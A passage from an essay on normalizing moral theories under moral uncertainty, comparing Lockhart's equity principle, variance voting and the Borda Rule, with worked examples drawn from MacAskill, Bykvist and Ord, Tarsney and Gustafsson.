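The conclusion depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that if distance is the largest gap on any single option, the nearest uniform theory lies halfway between the best and worst scores, at a distance of half the range. Equal distance then means equal range, which is Lockhart's rule. If distance is the sum of the gaps on all the options, the result is a third rule, based on the average distance from the median. They admit that straight-line distance "is not obviously correct", though it is mathematically attractive because it treats all directions alike. The 2020 book leaves out these alternatives and presents variance voting as the only rule that fits this reading of equal say. Lockhart's principle therefore has a better defence than it appears to have in the book.

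The argument from voting power is more damaging to Lockhart. In voting theory, a voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. The analogous question for a moral theory is what effect a tiny increase in one's credence in it would have if one knew nothing about how the rest of one's credence was divided.

When two options differ by some gap on a theory, a little extra credence in that theory can overturn a small lead in the totals. A larger gap lets the same extra credence overturn a larger lead, so the chance of changing the decision is proportional to the gap. If the decision does change, the improvement by that theory's standards equals the gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. So if two theories have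 equal variance, a little extra credence in either produces the same expected improvement by that theory's standards.

Lockhart could object that his democratic rule ignores how strongly voters feel, so the size of the improvement shouldn't count. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also show that if only the chance of changing the decision matters, the quantity to equalize is the average gap between options, not the range. Their proofs assume that all options are on a par before one knows anything about the credences.

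### A choice on which the rules disagree

In the table at the start of this section, variance voting gives the same answer as Lockhart's principle, because T2 has the same shape as T1 turned upside down. The rules can disagree when the shapes differ:

| Option | T1 (40%) | T2 (60%) | Equity principle | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | −0.45 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.45 |
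| D | 0 | 5 | 3 | −0.40 |

Both theories already run from 0 to 10, so Lockhart's rule averages the scores as they are, and B wins. Both theories also have a mean of 5, but the standard deviation is 5 on T1 and about 3.54 on T2. Variance voting therefore changes T1's scores to 1, 1, −1 and −1, and T2's to −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is now 2 on T1 and 2.83 on T2, which is enough to put C ahead.

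The two rules disagree over a fairly small range of credences. B wins under Lockhart's rule once the credence in T1 passes one third, and under variance voting once it passes about 41%. It's hard to say which rule is right between those thresholds. B is best on one theory and halfway between worst and best on the other, while C is best on one and joint worst on the other, so a cautious person might well side with Lockhart.

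### The murderer at the door

MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which they think Lockhart's rule is plainly wrong. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than saving 10 billion lives and nothing is worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have the same range of value, as Lockhart's rule requires, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

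The arithmetic is right. If a life of agony counts for as much as a life saved, the utilitarian scale is 20 billion lives long, and a family of four is one five-billionth of it. But the example relies on a broad version of the principle, which uses the best and worst of all conceivable options. Lockhart's own principle is narrow and uses only the actions available in the situation. MacAskill and colleagues say they are comparing broad versions at this point, but later in the chapter they tentatively conclude that narrow rules are better.

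If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, Lockhart's narrow principle tells her to lie, and so does narrow variance voting. The two always agree when there are just two options, as a short derivation shows:

1. Suppose that A is better than B by some amount d on a given theory.
2. Under the equity principle, A scores 1 and B scores 0, whatever d is.
3. Under variance voting, the mean is halfway between A and B. Each option is d/2 away from it, so the standard deviation is also d/2. A scores 1 and B scores −1, again whatever d is.
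4. Let p be the total credence in theories on which A is better, and q the total credence in theories on which B is better. A's lead over B is p − q under the equity principle and 2(p − q) under variance voting. Both rules choose A if p is greater than q, and B if q is greater than p.

Theories on which A and B are equal don't affect the result. Both rules therefore reduce to My Favorite Option. If the theories in the 51%–49% case were incomparable, narrow variance voting would lead to the same reckless choice as Lockhart's rule.

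It is also unclear whether the broad version of variance voting would let Sophie lie. When a theory has only two levels, the gap between them is at least two standard deviations, so a 1% credence in absolutism counts for at least 0.02 against the lie. Saving four people counts for 0.99 × 4 divided by the utilitarian theory's standard deviation, measured in lives. That exceeds 0.02 only if the standard deviation is below about 200 lives, on a scale that extends 10 billion lives in each direction. MacAskill and colleagues don't run this test on their own rule.

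### Narrow or broad

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that all narrow rules of this statistical kind agree in two-option choices, and use this result to argue against narrow rules. Suppose a person has 40% credence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A above C. Under these rules, she should choose B over A (with 70% of her credence behind it), C over B (70%) and A over C (60%), so her choices form a cycle. Partly for this reason they prefer broad rules, which also allow a decision about lying to matter more on Kantianism than on utilitarianism. Broad rules are harder to use because a person must know where an option stands among all possible options, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they aim to describe the correct choice, not to provide a practical method.

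In the 2020 book, MacAskill and Ord, now writing with Bykvist, take the opposite view, though they are "not confident". They argue that people can apply narrow rules, at least roughly, and that such rules work better when some options are incomparable within a theory. They dismiss Sepielli's complaints about stakes and inconsistency because variance voting is not an account of how incomparable theories really compare.

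MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord take more seriously the objection that removing an option nobody would choose can change which remaining option is best. One reason to forbid such changes is that a person with circular preferences might pay for a series of trades that leaves her worse off, but they cite recent work that disputes this. Another is that allowing them encourages tactical voting, but moral theories can't vote tactically.

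These replies don't address Sepielli's point about dominated courses of action. In the Monday and Tuesday choices above, narrow variance voting also recommends B and then C, although A and D are better on both theories. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises an objection of this kind against variance normalization.

Sophie's case is also a problem for narrow rules if she has a third option. Suppose she could set off a bomb that would kill a thousand people, which the absolutist theory forbids as strictly as lying. On Lockhart's scale, her family's four lives are then only 0.4% of the utilitarian range, so her 1% credence in absolutism outweighs them. Narrow variance voting, with the three options weighted equally, also implies that she should not lie. People nearly always have some dreadful option they would never consider, so this version of the example matters more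 than the broad one.

### Splitting options

Variance voting also depends on how one counts the options. In the example where the rules disagreed, C won by 0.45 to 0.40. Suppose C can be done with either the left hand or the right. If these count as separate options, the standard deviation falls slightly on T1, to 4.90, and rises on T2, to 3.74. B's advantage over C on T1 is now worth 0.4 × 10/4.90, or about 0.82, and C's advantage on T2 is worth 0.6 × 5/3.74, or about 0.80. B now wins, although nothing morally important has changed. Lockhart's rule gives B 7 and C 6 either way, because repeating a score doesn't affect the range.

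MacAskill and colleagues solve the problem with a measure, which gives each option a size so that all the sizes add up to 1. If A, B, C and D each have a size of 1/4 and C is split into two ways of doing it, each way has a size of 1/8 and the weighted variance stays the same. The measure can also help in Sophie's case. If the bomb option has a size below about 4% and the other two options share the rest equally, she should lie according to variance voting, but still not according to Lockhart's rule, however small the bomb option's size.

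But someone has to choose the sizes, and that choice can determine which option wins. If C has a size of 2/5 and A, B and D have 1/5 each, B wins again, by the same calculation as before. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the probabilities that a person would give to different options before she had any evidence. They acknowledge that, unless rationality fixes these probabilities, they are just a fact about her psychology. Equal say would then depend partly on which options she happened to find likely.

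Lockhart's rule needs no measure, but it needs a best and a worst option. On total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always improves a world, so a choice with no upper limit on population has no best option, and the equity principle gives no guidance. Variance voting can handle many such cases. If the possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and their measures are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the mean and variance are both 2. If the scores double while the measures halve, the mean is infinite and variance voting also fails. The lack of a best or worst option is a problem for Lockhart's narrow principle only if it occurs among the options actually available, which can't happen if there are finitely many of them.

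## Theories that only rank options, and theories that can be compared directly

The equity principle and variance voting both rescale numbers, so they apply only to theories on which it makes sense to ask how far apart two options are. MacAskill and colleagues think that some theories are ordinal, meaning that they only rank options. Their example is Kant's ethics, on which murder is less choiceworthy than lying, and lying is less choiceworthy than failing to help someone in need. They think it makes no sense to ask which of these two gaps is larger, even roughly.

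We can often use gambles to measure such gaps. If a utilitarian is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving two, the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. But this method works only for theories that treat gambles as expected utility theory requires. One requirement is that, for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is as choiceworthy as the middle one. Kant's ethics violates at least this requirement, according to MacAskill and colleagues, and other theories close to common sense may violate it or another.

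Lockhart considers two cases: theories that only sort options into right and wrong, and theories that have degrees of rightness. An ordinal theory with three or more ranks falls between them, and he may not have had such theories in mind. According to Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, the equity principle seems to give amounts of rightness to theories that lack them, but Lockhart may have assumed that every theory already had them.

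MacAskill and colleagues write on page 60 that the question of what to do when theories are ordinal and share no common measure "has not been discussed in the literature". That seems true of Lockhart, but not of everyone else. Tarsney cites 2012 work in which Ittay Nissan-Rozen borrowed ordinal rules from voting theory, and credits Sepielli with recognizing in his 2010 doctoral thesis that theories of different structure are hard to combine. MacAskill had also discussed the question himself in a 2016 article, so the sentence may be left over from an earlier draft.

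### The judge and the Borda Rule

MacAskill and colleagues treat theories as voters, weighted by credence, and look for a suitable voting system. Their main example is Julia, a judge who is very confident that the man on trial for murder is innocent. A crowd outside wants him convicted, and if she acquits him, they will riot and several people will die. If she calls a retrial, he will go free later, when a riot is much less likely. The columns below show how many other options each verdict beats according to each of the three theories she takes seriously.

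| Option | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common sense (34%) | Deontology (31%) | Borda score | Equity principle, middle option at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guilty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0.35 |
| B: retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 134 | 0.67 |
| C: innocent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 | 0.48 |

My Favorite Option picks the guilty verdict. But a retrial is almost as likely to be best, and Julia is certain that it is at least second best. The Borda Rule takes account of this. It multiplies the number of options that a given option beats on each theory by the credence in that theory (here in percentage points), and the retrial wins easily.

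The equity principle alone doesn't settle the case, because it sets the top of each ranking at 1 and the bottom at 0 but lets the middle option fall anywhere between. If the middle option is halfway, the totals are 0.35, 0.67 and 0.48, which are half the Borda scores. More generally, for rankings of n options without ties, the equity principle with evenly spaced ranks gives the Borda scores divided by n − 1. So for purely ordinal theories, the book's rule is Lockhart's rule plus the assumption that ranks are evenly spaced.

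In Julia's case, that assumption makes little difference if the middle option has the same value m on all three theories. The retrial then scores 0.34 + 0.66m, which always beats the acquittal's 0.31 + 0.34m and beats the guilty verdict's 0.35 once m is above about 0.015. But the three rankings also allow the spacing to differ between theories. If the retrial has value 0.1 on the utilitarian and deontological theories and the acquittal has value 0.9 on the common-sense one, the acquittal wins by 0.62 to 0.41.

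Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet extensions, voting systems that elect any candidate who beats every rival head to head. The retrial also wins under these systems. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because they violate Updating Consistency, the condition that raising one's credence in a theory should not make the outcome worse by that theory's standards.

In their example, Jane, a military commander, has four options and divides her credence among five theories in the ratio 5:3:3:4:1. A simple Condorcet method selects option D. She then hears new arguments for the fifth theory, and the ratio becomes 5:3:3:4:5. The method now selects B, although the fifth theory ranks D above B. Under the Borda Rule, the same arguments move her from A, which the fifth theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. (A footnote in the book gives the fifth theory a weight of 4 after the change, by mistake.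 With the right weight, A, B, C and D score 27, 30, 31 and 32.)

Other scoring systems also satisfy Updating Consistency. To single out the Borda Rule, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation, under which all the options are equally appropriate if, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose a person has 50% credence in a theory that ranks A over B over C, and 50% in one that reverses this ranking. Cancellation makes all three equally appropriate, but a cautious person might prefer B, which is certain not to be the worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they treat neutrality towards risk as the default when theories specify how much better one option is than another, so they should do the same when theories only rank options.

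### Ranks as quantities

That reply is questionable, because neutrality towards risk means valuing an even chance of a gain as much as a certain gain half the size, and steps in an ordinal ranking have no size. Tarsney makes a general objection of this kind. There are infinitely many ways to turn a ranking into numbers, and a truly ordinal theory gives no reason to choose one of them, so adding the numbers is "making things up". He admits that the charge of arbitrariness is hard to defend, because the Borda Rule has formal properties that other scoring systems lack.

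On page 108, MacAskill and colleagues deny that the scores represent choiceworthiness and treat them only as a means of reaching a decision. Claiming otherwise, they write, would be "to pretend that ordinal theories are really cardinal" (cardinal theories supply amounts, not just rankings). This is consistent with their defence of variance voting, but it doesn't fully answer Tarsney. Under the Borda Rule, a two-step difference in one theory's ranking outweighs a one-step difference in the ranking of a theory with one and a half times the credence, and neither theory supports that trade-off.

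Tarsney also describes a choice among a million options, of which only the first hundred are worth considering according to all ten ordinal theories. Nine of the theories also rank the bad options against one another, while the tenth ranks them as equal. He argues that once the ten theories' Borda scores are given the same variance, the option ranked highest by the tenth theory is guaranteed to win, even if that theory has only 1% of the credence.

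This is too strong. The standard deviation of the scores is about 577,000 on each of the nine theories and about 10,000 on the tenth, so a step in the tenth theory's ranking counts about 58 times as much. With 1% of the credence, the tenth theory has a little over a third of the total weight, and the other nine can outweigh it if they agree. Even so, a tie among options that nobody would choose should not multiply a theory's influence by 58.

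### From several steps to one

MacAskill had once favoured Condorcet extensions, which the book rejects. In *Moral uncertainty and intertheoretic comparisons of value* (2010), he argued that no other procedure is satisfactory if theories are incomparable. By the time of his doctoral thesis, he was using voting theory to defend expected choiceworthiness against the problem of ordinal theories.

People usually have credence in theories of several kinds at once. MacAskill and colleagues first consider a procedure with several steps, which they say is very similar to one in MacAskill's BPhil thesis of 2010 (they cite it under a different title):

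1. Take the expectation over theories that share a scale.
2. Use variance voting to combine the result with interval-scale theories that have no common scale.
3. Use the Borda Rule to combine that result with the ordinal theories.

They reject it because of cases like this one, in which T2 and T3 share a scale:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (ordinal) | 4/9 | best | middle | worst |
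| T2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Together, T2 and T3 slightly favour C. The procedure reduces them to a single ranking, C over B over A, which has 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If the person loses all her credence in T2, T1 has 4/7 of the credence and T3 has 3/7, so A wins. Losing credence in a theory that favours A has made A the appropriate option, which violates Updating Consistency.

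Their one-step replacement gives the Borda scores of each ordinal theory the same variance as the scores of each interval-scale theory, treats theories that share a scale as a group with a single variance, and then takes the expectation over all the theories. In the example, all three theories space the options evenly, so 6/9 of the credence supports A and 3/9 supports C. A wins with or without T2.

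MacAskill and colleagues report Tarsney's objection that even this rule fails when a person is also unsure of the facts. Suppose T1 supplies amounts, and the rows for T2 and T3 show one theory under two factual possibilities. If the person averages over the facts first, that theory gives C 12 and A 8, and C wins with 5/9 of the credence. But A wins if she then rules out the possibility on which the theory favours A.

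MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that the decision-maker should average over facts and theories together. This overrules any moral theory that tells people to treat risk differently, and they endorse the rule only "very tentatively". They call the result "a sort of extension" of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, and add that MacAskill at first took ordinal and incomparable theories as reasons to reject that principle as a general account. The result also brings them closer to Lockhart, who put every theory on one scale and took a single average.

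Tarsney instead defends a two-stage procedure as the least bad option. In his example, Betty can save five people by destroying a runaway truck, but this would kill its innocent driver and burn its cargo of great art. She has 30% credence in a theory on which only pleasure counts, which mildly favours destroying the truck, and 30% in one on which art also counts, which strongly opposes it. Two further theories only classify acts as permissible or not. She has 25% credence in the one that permits destroying the truck and 15% in the one that forbids it.

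Under My Favorite Option, she should fire, by 55% to 45%. If she first averages the two theories that supply amounts, their average counts against firing, and she should hold back by 75% to 25%. This procedure uses the available amounts without making up any for the other theories. But it also puts the combined weight of the averaged theories behind one option even when the result among them is close, which is why MacAskill and colleagues gave up their own version.

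### Two readings of the equity principle

MacAskill and colleagues think any equalizing rule is a mistake for theories that already share a scale. Whether Lockhart made this mistake depends on what his principle is for. On page 82, they write that it could be a rule for deciding between incomparable theories or a claim about how theories actually compare. In chapter 4, they treat it as a decision rule because Lockhart says that the best options "should be considered equal", not that they are equal. In chapter 5, they criticize it as a claim about how theories compare. They quote his remark about fair competition among theories in both chapters.

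Other authors also disagree about whether the principle compares theories. Sepielli's objection about inconsistent comparisons applies only if the principle is a method of comparison. Tarsney describes it as one that treats the theories' best options as equal in value, and their worst options as equal in value. Gustafsson counts a variant of it among the approaches that avoid comparisons altogether. Lockhart wanted the principle so that he could show that a person can hedge between theories, and it could serve that purpose on either reading.

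The case against the second reading starts with two forms of utilitarianism. They agree about human welfare, but on one of them only humans count, while on the other all sentient creatures do. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that an animal's life has half the value of a human's, and that only three outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Only humans count | All sentient creatures count | The same theory after applying the broad equity principle |
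|---|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

The natural comparison gives a human life the same value on both theories. Under the equity principle, a person who comes to believe that animals matter must also conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she thought. Variance voting, if read as a claim about how the theories really compare, similarly leaves a human life with about 22% of its former value. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and use variance voting only for theories that can't be compared.

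The choice of scale affects decisions. Suppose a person must choose between 100 humans with no animals and 90 humans with 800 animals. The outcomes score 100 and 90 if only humans count, and 100 and 490 if animals count too. On the natural scale, she should choose the outcome with animals once her credence that they count passes 2.5%. On the broad equity scale, the threshold is about 11%. On Lockhart's narrow version, it is 50% because there are only two options.

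Four further arguments similarly rely on beliefs that a person can reasonably hold but that any such rule excludes. In one, Meursault loses his moral beliefs one at a time, first about art, then about other people, and finally about his own happiness. He thinks less is at stake after each loss. But if every theory must have the same range, each loss makes his remaining values more important, until he loses the last one and the stakes suddenly drop to zero.

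Abel is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but he knows how he would weigh them if both did. By his weights, one option offers pleasure worth 100, a second offers achievement worth 200, and a third offers half of each. If he divides his credence equally between the view that only pleasure counts and the view that only achievement does, the options score 50, 100 and 75. The equity principle scores all three at 50 because it ignores his weights, the one thing he is sure of. Beth, by contrast, believes that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both had value, but the principle compares them anyway.

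The last argument concerns theories that agree on every ranking and every proportion, but differ in how much is at stake. Sophie, who has always given extra weight to her family and friends, decides that everyone's welfare counts equally. She could mean that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always has. On the second view, more is at stake in every choice. MacAskill and colleagues call it an amplified version of the first, but an equalizing rule treats the two as the same.

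MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose a universal scale. Two physical theories can disagree about an object's mass because mass is a real quantity that both describe. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that choiceworthiness is also a real quantity, so moral theories can assign different amounts of it to the same option. Theories then no longer get equal say, and one with higher stakes may determine nearly every choice. For example, some utilitarians count only people who already exist, about 7 billion by the book's figure, while others also count future people, whose expected number is at least in the tens of trillions. Far more is at stake on the second view. MacAskill and colleagues accept this consequence, which also arises with uncertainty about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody would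 have made that outcome count for less to give other hypotheses an equal say.

Gustafsson grants the universal scale for the sake of argument and asks how a person should divide her credence between utilitarianism and an amplified version of it. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally, so the division is again arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues think intuition gives some guidance. A theory on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country has a million times the value it has on utilitarianism is clearly less credible than one on which the values are similar. This intuition excludes absurd ratios, but it will rarely help anyone choose between ratios of one and three.

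### Choices that are worse on every theory

If direct comparisons are this doubtful, a rule that does without them looks attractive. Gustafsson argues that such rules have a worse defect. A person has equal credence in T1 and T2 and is about to read a new paper that will favour one of them, though she doesn't know which. The choice she then faces depends on the result:

| The paper favours | Option | T1 | T2 |
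|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Suppose that the paper will raise her credence in the theory it favours to 0.6. With only two options, the Borda Rule, narrow variance voting and the variant of Lockhart's principle all choose the option that the more probable theory prefers, so she goes up in either case. But before she reads the paper, she can calculate that if T1 is true, the paper has a 0.6 chance of favouring T1. Going up in either case then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down in either case is worth 4. The values are the same if T2 is true. In general, if her credence in the favoured theory will rise by ε, going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below ¼.

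The argument compares plans only within each theory, so a defender of these rules can't reply that the theories are incomparable. As in the Monday and Tuesday choices, the problem is that narrow rules change the exchange rate between theories. Let a unit on T2 be worth k units on T1. Going up has the higher expected value only if k is below 0.5 when the paper favours T1, and only if k is above 2 when it favours T2, so no fixed rate supports going up both times.

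It may seem strange for the stakes to depend on a paper's contents, so Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a separate random event determines them. In this version, the rules lead to a plan worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, with ε below ⅓, even though another plan is worth 6 on each.

He considers two ways to avoid this problem. The person could choose a plan before reading the paper and stick to it, but then she would be ignoring moral evidence, and it is hard to see why her earlier view should bind her. She could instead use a broad rule, but Gustafsson replies that such rules fail for theories without limits, such as total utilitarianism, and that a measure based on her earliest probabilities would wrongly make her present choice depend on her past expectations.

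Tarsney accepts the underlying point, noting that methods which equalize range or variance avoid such sequences only if they apply to something wider than a single choice, such as all the options a person will face in her lifetime. This counts against the book's tentative preference for narrow rules, and against Lockhart's principle as he stated it. Gustafsson previously defended My Favorite Theory, which fails the same test. He now thinks that maximizing expected moral value may be the best approach, even if the exchange rate between theories is arbitrary, provided that the rate stays the same across choices.
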